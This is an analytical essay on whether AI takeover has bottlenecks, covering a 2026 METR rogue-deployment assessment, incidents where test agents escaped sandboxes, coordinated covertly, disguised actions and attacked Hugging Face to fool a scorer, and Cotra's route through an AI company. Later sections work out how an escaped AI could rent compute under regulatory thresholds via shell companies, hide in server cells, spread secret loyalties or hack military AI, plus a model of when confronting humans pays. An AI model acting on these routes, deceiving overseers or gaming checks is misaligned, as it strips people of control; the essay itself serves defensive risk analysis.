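The broadest evidence on whether agents could already do this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue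 deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The evidence on means was mixed. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On opportunity, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitoring systems with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. AI models relied on readable reasoning for hard tasks, so METR judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would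 be very hard for them.

The evidence on motive is the least alarming for takeover. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that starts an extra copy of itself to finish its work has a motive for a small rogue deployment, but it may have no reason to keep the copy running afterwards.

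The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and redact private information. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), released by METR in October 2026, assessed only Anthropic's account of its own risks and relied solely on the company's report, so it does not replace a second look inside all four developers.

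### What the 2026 incidents required

By October 2026, AI agents had broken out of restricted environments and into other people's systems. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes these events from full escape and from infiltration by an AI insider, both of which he still considers hypothetical. His main example, the July attack on Hugging Face, shows how much harm agents can do without copying themselves out.

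For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. It began when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

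OpenAI says, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also exposed a limited amount of private data.

The agents could do all of this over a network, without taking the weights with them. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, which draws on OpenAI's report and the independent investigation, concludes that the agents did not replicate, earn money or buy computing power. They did use outside computing power without permission, both on Hugging Face's servers and on another platform, but other people were paying for every machine. The paper's conclusion is weaker evidence than a forensic search that found no stray copy of the weights would be, but the incident shows that an AI can attack outside systems without first completing an escape.

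The attack does not show that an AI could take over without escaping. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the runs after its monitoring flagged them on 19 July. The agents were trying to pass a test, and ITWeb reports that their efforts did not improve their scores. To take over, they would have had to seek lasting power, turn access to some servers into control of an economy or a state, and keep that control while people tried to take it back.

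The attack also doesn't fit neatly into METR's definition of a rogue deployment, which is agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. OpenAI had started the agents itself, but had not permitted them to work together or to attack another company.

Even so, the attack weakens some of the reassurance in the spring assessment. A lasting rogue deployment would probably need many agents to cooperate, and these agents cooperated without instructions from people. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records evaluated. The disguises the researchers saw were small in scale and intended for the automated scorer, but the same techniques could mislead a human investigator.

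In other incidents in 2026, an internet connection was also enough for agents to reach outside systems. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations. METR was investigating those incidents in October.

During a test by the British AI Security Institute, an agent created an account on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and GitHub later had to help remove what the agent had left there. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the testers had deliberately given the agent internet access, so it did not escape. Counting such cases as escapes overstates how far agents have progressed toward the later stages of self-exfiltration.

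Later in October, about 40 agents in a test by Trajectory Labs tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, to find answers to problems that did not exist. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI had not independently verified this. Trajectory Labs suspended its safety tests on 2 November. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent* (2026) reports that the testers had repeatedly told the agents never to give up. Given those instructions, the agents' persistence is weak evidence that they had aims of their own.

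A more capable group of agents might gain access to machines that lasts beyond the test it started in. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. This would not necessarily require self-exfiltration, because hijacked machines can take orders from a model that runs somewhere else. But if that model ran only on its developer's servers, the developer could stop the orders by shutting it down. The AI itself would survive the shutdown only if some machine outside the developer's control ran a model.

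### Cotra's route through the company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, has described how an AI might take over without leaving its developer. Writing in a personal capacity, she said that, compared with the cheating incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. The route she has in mind runs through the AI company itself:

1. Agents establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside the company.
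2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that might expose it.
3. People at the company go on supplying computers and building more capable models.
4. The agents recruit the new models and try to make sure they share the group's aims. The new models then hide and expand the deployment further.
5. The company delegates more of its work to these systems, until they control its operations and the development of future AI.
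6. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on the same systems, which makes it possible for the AIs to seize hard power.

The AIs in this sequence never have to copy their weights out of the company's systems, because the company provides the computers, pays for the electricity and trains the successors. If the sequence is feasible, self-exfiltration is a common step rather than a bottleneck.

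One reader of Cotra's argument listed possible means of takeover, including advanced nanotechnology, biological agents, nuclear weapons and a sudden coup by robots, and thought that most of them would not be available within six months. Another reader replied that Cotra's date was only for the start of the sequence. She expected agents to be capable of a hidden, lasting deployment within about six months of her August 2026 essay, which is a much weaker claim than a takeover by then. The objection still exposes a gap at the end of the sequence, because an AI that controls an AI company does not thereby control an army. Cotra fills this gap by assuming that governments will depend on the company's systems, but they might keep the ability to operate without them.

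Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to other machines. Complete isolation might well have prevented the July attack. Cutting off only the internet would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have closed the internal service through which the agents sent most of their messages. Cutting off the internet would also do little against Cotra's sequence, which takes place inside the developer. A company that wanted to block that sequence by isolation would have to keep AI agents away from its own research systems, and would lose much of the work it wants them to do.

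One reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description of the attack. The reader thought the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information or influencing the scorer was a useful way to do that. This is a serious objection to the early steps, because an agent that wants only to pass a test has no obvious reason to maintain a secret foothold for years. Cotra agrees that the July agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy or to pursue a long-term plan, but she thinks they easily could have done so if they had focused on fooling human investigators. Even if she is right about their abilities, her sequence also needs agents with lasting aims.

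The number of steps also lowers the chance of the whole sequence. If each of the six had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be about 26%. These figures are only illustrative, and the later chances might be much higher if the agents had compromised the company's monitoring. But the dependence on earlier steps also helps the defenders if they act soon enough. Until the company loses control of its own operations, it can still switch off the machines if someone there discovers a reason to.

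## Whether an AI must obtain its own computing power and money

Having computing power is a bottleneck for an AI that plans a takeover, because the AI has to run somewhere. A model stored on a disk does nothing until it runs on chips, which use electricity. It produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token takes a new round of arithmetic. If a model has 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and uses a quarter of them for each token, then each token takes 5 trillion operations, by the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter in use.

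An AI that its developer already runs has some computing power from the start, and on Cotra's route the company keeps supplying more, so the AI doesn't have to acquire its own. Controls on who obtains chips can therefore stop only the routes in which an AI leaves its developer or needs more computing power than its developer will give it. Those routes include many of the best-known takeover stories, so blocking them all at a single step would still be valuable.

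### The case for a chokepoint

Governments try to keep terrorists from building nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the same way. Few companies can make the chips that run leading models, most AI computing power sits in large data centres, and chips are physical objects that can be counted. The proposal is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, but an escaped AI would need the same chips.

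Under the proposal, a seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Trusted companies could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move to the authorities. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and satellite images would reveal undeclared sites. The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known places. It could switch itself off in the wrong country, or stop working unless a trusted authority regularly renewed its permission.

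If all of this worked, it would make stolen and smuggled chips much less useful, but it would do less about rented ones. A chip in a licensed data centre is permitted to run whoever the customer is, so it would also run for an AI that rented it under a false name. The comparison with uranium is weakest here, because nobody can rent uranium by the hour over the internet.

Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to think that chip controls can limit who builds powerful models. But an escaped model has already been trained, at its developer's expense, and needs only enough chips to run.

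### How well anyone tracks chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Epoch AI thinks anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected.

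Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. According to press reports, its data centres hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia "counted every one".

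If it is hard to establish whether 50,000 chips are missing, a few dozen are unlikely to attract attention. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The non-profit found that such chips are often part of large orders for many other products, which makes them hard for regulators to spot. Larger chip orders attract more scrutiny, but that does not always stop them. Nvidia's staff inspected one order for 2,400 chips because of its size, yet Epoch AI still lists those chips as smuggled.

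Chip tracking improved in late 2026. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had recommended that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip changed owner abroad. Nvidia has since developed software, Fleet Intelligence, that can report a chip's location. At first most customers could choose whether to use it, and Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia did not automatically receive the locations.

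On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* says this covers over 100,000 chips. That is probably no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has announced no penalties. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that a bill to make location tracking or a similar check compulsory for exported chips was close to passing in early December.

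These measures aim to keep chips out of China. They would help against an AI that smuggled servers to a hidden site, but a tracker that shows a server is in Malaysia does not identify who is using it.

### The dispute over rented servers

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues that an AI able to copy itself, cover its own costs and adapt to avoid detection would be almost impossible to eliminate. He thinks much depends on whether a copy can earn as much as its chips cost. If a chip costs $1 an hour and the AI can steadily earn that much, its copies can pay for more copies, and their number grows roughly exponentially until something else limits it.

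In the discussion that followed, one critic replied that such AIs would live at the fringes of society while people hunted them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their AIs, but with far fewer chips. The more copies they ran, the easier they would be to find. The critic thought it would be hard to stop the crimes that might fund them, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computers. This is plausible because a fraudster can pick victims anywhere in the world, whereas anyone renting many computers has to use a company that can check its customers and close their accounts.

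Another participant doubted that anyone could restrict access to legal computing power, since this would mean controlling everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s. A supporter of this view said an AI could get round such controls by recruiting people to buy chips in shops, taking deliveries through intermediaries or having someone set up a fake start-up. It could keep small groups of servers in ordinary office buildings and run them as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one would not expose the others. Someone else said they had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without any identity check. This is only one anecdote, but three such servers have enough memory for a large model.

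The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a small population of escaped AIs could survive for years without threatening to take over. The critic was asking whether rogue AIs could become powerful, while the participant who listed these methods claimed that AIs of about human ability might be hard to eliminate. That participant did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's chips or compete with a well-funded company, and expected the AIs' position to worsen as people handled newer chips more carefully.

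A US rule issued in November 2026 supports the critic up to a point, because it shows that a government can extend export controls to rented computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to these controls. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. It also covers chips already installed abroad and access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)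 notes that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

However, the rule would miss most of the rentals in the forum discussion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100s. The checks cover a customer's nationality and ownership. If an AI rented 100 chips through a shell company in Portugal, the rental would be under the threshold and the company would pass the nationality check.

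### What one copy and a thousand copies cost

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 640. If each parameter takes one byte (8 bits), a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes, or two servers with some memory to spare. Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits, which halves the memory it needs but may make it slightly worse.

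*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites a market rate of nearly $3 an hour to rent an H100 in August 2026. From October, the neocloud Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for on-demand use of one, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table uses these two prices and a 720-hour month. The model sizes are assumptions, because leading developers generally keep theirs secret.

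| Model | Memory for weights | H100s rented | One copy, per month | A thousand copies, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1,000 GB | 16 | $35,000–$52,000 | $35–52 million |
| 10 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 5,000 GB | 80 | $173,000–$259,000 | $173–259 million |
| 10 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 10,000 GB | 160 | $346,000–$518,000 | $346–518 million |

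Newer chips hardly change the cost. A single server with eight Nvidia B200s could hold the smallest model, but at $5.50 to $8.50 per chip-hour it would cost about $32,000 to $49,000 a month. Long contracts may be cheaper. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a quote in eastern China for 128 servers at 84,000 yuan (roughly $12,000) each per month. That one commercial order would be enough for 64 copies of the smallest model or six of the largest.

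The last column overstates what an AI would need to do a thousand jobs at once, because one copy of the weights can serve many agents. A participant in the forum discussion estimated that 20 servers, joined by ordinary data-centre connections, could produce about 15,000 tokens a second from a 10-trillion-parameter model. If each agent used 50 tokens a second, one copy could support 300 agents, and four copies could support more than a thousand on 640 chips, for about $1.4 million to $2.1 million a month. This is still below the threshold in the US rule, even for a Chinese customer.

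Sharing also makes Segerie's condition easier to meet. The largest model in the table costs $480 to $720 an hour to run, but 300 agents sharing it could cover that if each earned $1.60 to $2.40 an hour. If they earned twice their costs and could always find more machines and more work, they could double their number every month, and one copy would become 1,024 in ten months.

Both conditions would soon fail. One commenter pointed out that legitimate companies would sell the same kind of work, and that competition would push the price down towards the cost of the chips. An escaped AI would also have to pay for false identities and replace the machines it lost. Crime could bring in more money, but victims and police would respond as the crime grew.

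Machines may also be harder to find than money. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer in September 2026 who offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month rental, well above the usual price, and found none available. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites rent increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. This shortage gives people some unplanned protection, which could end when chip production catches up.

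### What money buys and what can replace it

Money is useful to an AI because it can buy whatever a plan lacks, but the AI can also get each of those things without buying it.

| What an AI might buy | What could replace the purchase |
|---|---|
| Computers | Hijacked machines; a supporter's servers; its developer's data centre |
| Labour | More copies of itself; volunteers; the staff of a company that follows its advice |
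| Access, such as passwords or meetings with officials | Stolen credentials; permissions that come with its work; persuasion |

An AI may also control money it does not own. A company that uses an agent to buy advertising or cloud services has to give it a budget. If the agent spends part of that budget on its own aims, the payments still come from a real company through an authorised account, so a bank has little reason to question them. The company can more easily notice, since it can compare what the agent bought with what it was told to buy.

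Gaining control of money is a common step in AI takeover, but it is not a bottleneck. An AI that stays with its developer can let the developer pay for everything, and one that governs through its advice may never make a payment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used other people's servers without earning or spending anything. Every route requires somebody to pay for chips and electricity, but that need not be the AI, and whoever pays may not know what the hardware is being used for.

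An AI could more easily steal computing power instead of paying for it at small scale than at large scale. To run the smallest model on hijacked chips for a month, it would have to steal computing time worth $35,000 to $52,000, which a careless owner might overlook. To run a thousand copies of the largest model, it would have to hijack 160,000 high-memory chips, and most such chips are in professionally managed data centres whose customers complain when their work slows down. At that scale, the AI would probably do better to steal money and pay for the chips.

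A large AI operation is therefore likely to buy computing power at some point, which leaves records. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that investigators look for unusual bills and patterns in these purchases. This seems more practical than trying to block every way an AI could earn or steal money. It would not catch an AI that hijacked computers or ran on its developer's machines, but it would make it riskier for an AI to grow by buying computing power.

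### How the answer changes with scale

Nobody can reliably keep a capable escaped AI from getting enough computing power to run a few copies of itself. Sixteen chips cost less per month than many small businesses spend on wages, and two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Many routes to takeover include acquiring computing power, but at this scale it is a poor chokepoint because the AI could rent, buy, borrow or break into the chips.

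A thousand copies of the largest model would be much harder to conceal. Their 20,000 servers would draw about 200 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia reallocated about a third as much, 68.4 megawatts, when it ended the company's contract in April 2026. A site of that size needs a grid connection, a supplier willing to sell it tens of thousands of chips, and a building, which satellites can see.

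An AI would need even more to rival a leading laboratory. According to Epoch AI, 660,000 H100-equivalents was comparable to what xAI had at the end of 2025. Renting that many H100s at the prices in the table would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.1 billion a month. In less than two months, the rent would add up to as much money as the alleged Supermicro scheme involved.

The smuggling estimate is the same 660,000, so this much computing power can apparently escape control, though under easier conditions than a single AI would face. The smuggled chips reached many buyers over about two years, in a country where selling them is legal and where the government had little reason to seize them. A single AI would have to bring them all under its command while most governments wanted to stop it. The comparison would be more worrying if one government decided to shelter the AI.

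Authorities can also be slow to act on what they can see. Megaspeed had been under investigation for more than a year when the US Commerce Department added it to its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An AI that could double its resources every few months might outgrow an investigation that took that long.

An AI might not have to match a laboratory working at full speed. In the forum discussion, one participant worried that if developers slowed down because misalignment had turned out to be a serious problem, escaped AIs would have no reason to slow down too, and their existence could make developers less willing to pause. The critic answered that a world able to coordinate a large slowdown could also cut off most of the chips that rogue AIs depended on. Another commenter thought that an AI that was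 good at hacking would not need to do its own research, because it could steal the laboratories' latest models. It would avoid the cost of training them but would still need chips to run them.

An AI could also acquire resources on this scale openly, through a company with human directors, real customers and bank loans. The company's data centre would be publicly known, and its chips would all report their correct locations. It would have little to hide except that an AI made its decisions, and investigators would need help from its employees to discover that.

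## Whether every route needs human cooperation or physical force

An AI with as many chips as a leading laboratory would still need somebody to repair them and keep the power stations running, and some way to stop people from cutting the cables. Software can't do either by itself. This suggests another bottleneck, which is that every takeover must end with the AI in control of people, weapons or production.

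### People, weapons or production

An AI with decisive power can get its way in the physical world even when people object. Otherwise, people could walk into its data centres and switch it off. Every route to takeover must therefore provide this ability, which makes it a bottleneck. But this follows almost directly from the meaning of "decisive power", so it does little to help a defender decide what to guard.

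The claim is that a takeover needs at least one of three means, so an AI could do without any one of them. With enough robots, it would need no human helpers. If an army already followed its advice, it would need no weapons of its own. If people kept their factories running for it, it would not have to run any itself.

Threats could also replace force. In one scenario from RAND, an American research organisation, an AI controls water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. People might obey the AI to avoid losing their water.

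Human labour comes closest to being necessary today, because robots cannot yet do all the work that keeps chips, mines and power stations running. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once manufacturers make many more, but adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

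Until capable robots are common, every route depends on people who keep going to work, but they need not know they are helping a misaligned AI. An engineer who repairs a power station doesn't know which of its customers is such an AI. Defenders can ask people not to help it, but they can't ask everyone to stop generating electricity. The protection that comes from an AI needing human workers could also fade quickly once capable robots are common. RAND warns that millions of robots might then be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI.

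### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer led RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* and describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

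The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer writes that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team could not rule out extinction by disease, but the AI would have to find a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

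Greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team as saying it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios. It would need the objective of causing extinction, because none of the scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of key physical systems, such as chemical factories. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough to succeed. It would also have to keep working without people to maintain it, because it would still have to kill the last survivors after society had collapsed.

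The last requirement is the most certain, because an AI that still needs human maintainers cannot finish killing everyone. The need for human help is less certain. The Sociable reports that, in the disease scenario, RAND thought an AI could act physically through either people or generally capable robots. An AI with such robots might not need to persuade anyone, though it might still have to hide from people. The researchers also noted that an adversary might combine several methods, so a method that would leave survivors by itself could still contribute to extinction.

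A takeover does not require everything on this list.

| What RAND thinks extinction requires | Whether a takeover requires it |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, but people who follow the AI's instructions could operate them |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | On many routes, but less so if people openly hand over power |
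| The ability to operate without human maintainers | No, as long as living people keep maintaining it |

Evidence that extinction is difficult is only weak evidence that takeover is difficult, because an AI that depends on human electricians has a good reason to keep them alive but no reason to let them decide anything important. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" a general-purpose AI, whether or not anybody dies.

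Takeover is harder than extinction in one respect. An AI that rules living people has to keep preventing them from striking, rebelling or building a rival AI, whereas extinction leaves nobody to resist.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that groups have seized power over countries by many routes, including military coups, armed uprisings and the gradual removal of checks on a leader. These routes share a bottleneck because they all depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going.

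Sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation by doing the work itself. Forethought is concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It considered such systems far more capable than the AI of April 2025. If they replaced soldiers, a coup leader would no longer need the soldiers' loyalty. Replacing part of the army could be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

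The report is about people who use AI to seize power. Several of its mechanisms would also work for a misaligned AI acting for itself, but in some of these the human leader supplies something the AI would have to get elsewhere.

| Mechanism | What the human leader supplies | What changes without a human leader |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one person | The authority to give orders | The AI must forge the orders, persuade that person or control the weapons directly |
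| Secret loyalty that each generation of AI builds into the next | The first instruction to build it in | The AI passes on its own aim instead |
| Hacking of military AI | Access to the best hacking system | Little, if the AI can act without permission |
| Secret production of weapons | Money, factories and legal cover | An AI must already run a company or agency |
| Conventional coup, or removal of checks on power | A claim to office that others might accept | The AI probably needs a human figurehead |

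Secret loyalty carries over best from human-led coups to AI takeover. In Forethought's version, a chief executive tells AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and the loyalty eventually reaches systems the army uses. A misaligned AI could pass on its own aim in the same way, as in Cotra's sequence, but it would have no executive to order the work or send inquisitive staff away.

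An AI whose aim arose by accident would have an advantage over an executive who inserted a loyalty into a model. Forethought wants auditors to inspect training data and code because inserting a loyalty may require techniques that leave traces there. An accidental aim might leave no evidence of tampering, so auditors would have to find it by studying the model itself.

Hacking also carries over well, though it would only work once armies have deployed many autonomous weapons. Forethought thinks that one AI project might design most of these weapons, and that the weapons might share software and therefore weaknesses. An AI that found a shared weakness could disable or capture much of an army at once. If several independent projects supplied the weapons, the AI would have to find several weaknesses.

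The few-battalions argument is weaker for an AI. In a human coup, other officers may stand aside because they think resistance is hopeless or expect life under the new government to be tolerable. They would have more reason to fight if they knew that an AI was taking power for itself. The AI could avoid this resistance by acting through a general or a president, or by misleading the officers about what was happening. In one of Forethought's scenarios, conspirators hack an AI adviser that most of the army uses, and it tells everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. An AI adviser with its own aims could send the same message without human conspirators.

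A human coup could also prepare the way for an AI takeover. Forethought warns that a leader might unwittingly use misaligned AI to take power, and hold it only until the AI seized it. By then the leader might have replaced the soldiers and officials who could have stopped the AI, so it would have only a few people left to overcome. Forethought proposes requiring several people to approve large military operations, and giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. Both measures would help against either the leader or the AI.

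Control of one country would not by itself give an AI control of the world. Forethought argues that a successful coup in the country that leads in AI might eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world, if rapid progress had made that country dominant. If several countries had AI and weapons of similar strength, an AI that seized one government would still face the others.

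### Harm without a decisive step

It is easier to identify a moment when somebody might stop a coup than a moment when somebody might stop what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative catastrophe. Kasirzadeh contrasts these with decisive catastrophes, in which a single superintelligence reaches nearly every important system and quickly gains strength. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage part of society, and the damage spreads and combines over years until a further shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

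She illustrates the accumulative case with a story set in 2040. AI has helped spread manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and violations of people's rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

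Kasirzadeh argues that once society is fragile enough, even a modest shock could set off a collapse. Better protection of the power grids against attack would prevent the collapse in this particular scenario, but a banking crisis or an epidemic might later cause one.

The earlier disruptions do not provide a bottleneck either. Suppose each of the five adds one unit of damage, and society cannot recover from a shock once the total reaches four. If defenders eliminate one disruption, the other four are still enough, but if they reduce all five by a quarter, the total is 3.75 and society can still recover. In this simple model only the total matters, so defenders should reduce damage wherever they can do so with the least effort. If one disruption makes the others worse, as distrust might, it deserves more attention than its own damage would justify.

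For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh suggests centralised control, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She accepts that such monitoring needs much more development. It would also be hard to know how close society was to the threshold, because nobody has observed a collapse of this kind.

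One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

Her 2040 story ends in chaos, with no AI in charge, so it is a route to catastrophe but not to takeover. A gradual transfer of power to AI systems is accumulative and does end in takeover. It still has a functional bottleneck, because people must lose the ability to take power back. An institution could check part of that ability by working without its AI for a week each year to see whether its staff still knew how. But defenders cannot guard this bottleneck in one place, because thousands of companies, ministries and armies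 would each have to run this check, and competition would tempt them to stop.

### An AI that waits

An AI that depends on human industry might end that dependence without fighting anyone. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that a capable AI could cooperate with people while it built an industrial base in space. Machines do not need air or farmland, and Mars may have most of the raw materials they would use. At first, the AI would need to import precision parts and specialised tools from Earth. Over time it would make more of these itself, until people could no longer stop it by cutting off supplies. Potapov thinks this might be nearly feasible within several decades to a century, given much better robots.

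Potapov presents this as a reason to expect less conflict. He starts from a model by Saklakov in which an AI faces some chance of shutdown at every step, and can accept a one-time loss to confront people and remove that risk. Potapov points out that both the chance and the loss would change. While the AI needs imports from Earth, confrontation could ruin its plans. As it becomes independent, people have less power to shut it down, so it gains less from defeating them.

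A simplified version of the model shows how this works and where it could fail. Suppose an AI gains one unit of value at each step and values each step 1% less than the one before. If nobody could shut it down, its future would be worth 100 units. If it cooperates and people have a constant chance *p* of shutting it down after each step, its future is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × (1 − *p*)). The inputs below are invented.

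| | While it depends on Earth | When it is almost independent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at each step | 1% | 0.1% |
| Value of cooperating | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| Cost of confrontation | 60 | 5 |
| Value of confronting people | 40 | 95 |
| Better choice for the AI | Cooperate | Confront |

When the AI becomes independent, its gain from removing the risk of shutdown falls from about 50 units to 9, as Potapov expects. But it also loses less from confrontation. In this example the loss falls further than the gain, so the AI cooperates at first and attacks later. If the later loss were above 9 units, it would keep cooperating.

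Potapov argues that an independent AI would have lost much of its motive for late conflict, because it would no longer need Earth's resources or fear human control. This is plausible for an AI that wants only to be left alone, but less reassuring for one whose aims concern the Earth or the people on it. Potapov does not claim that independence would make an AI benevolent or solve alignment.

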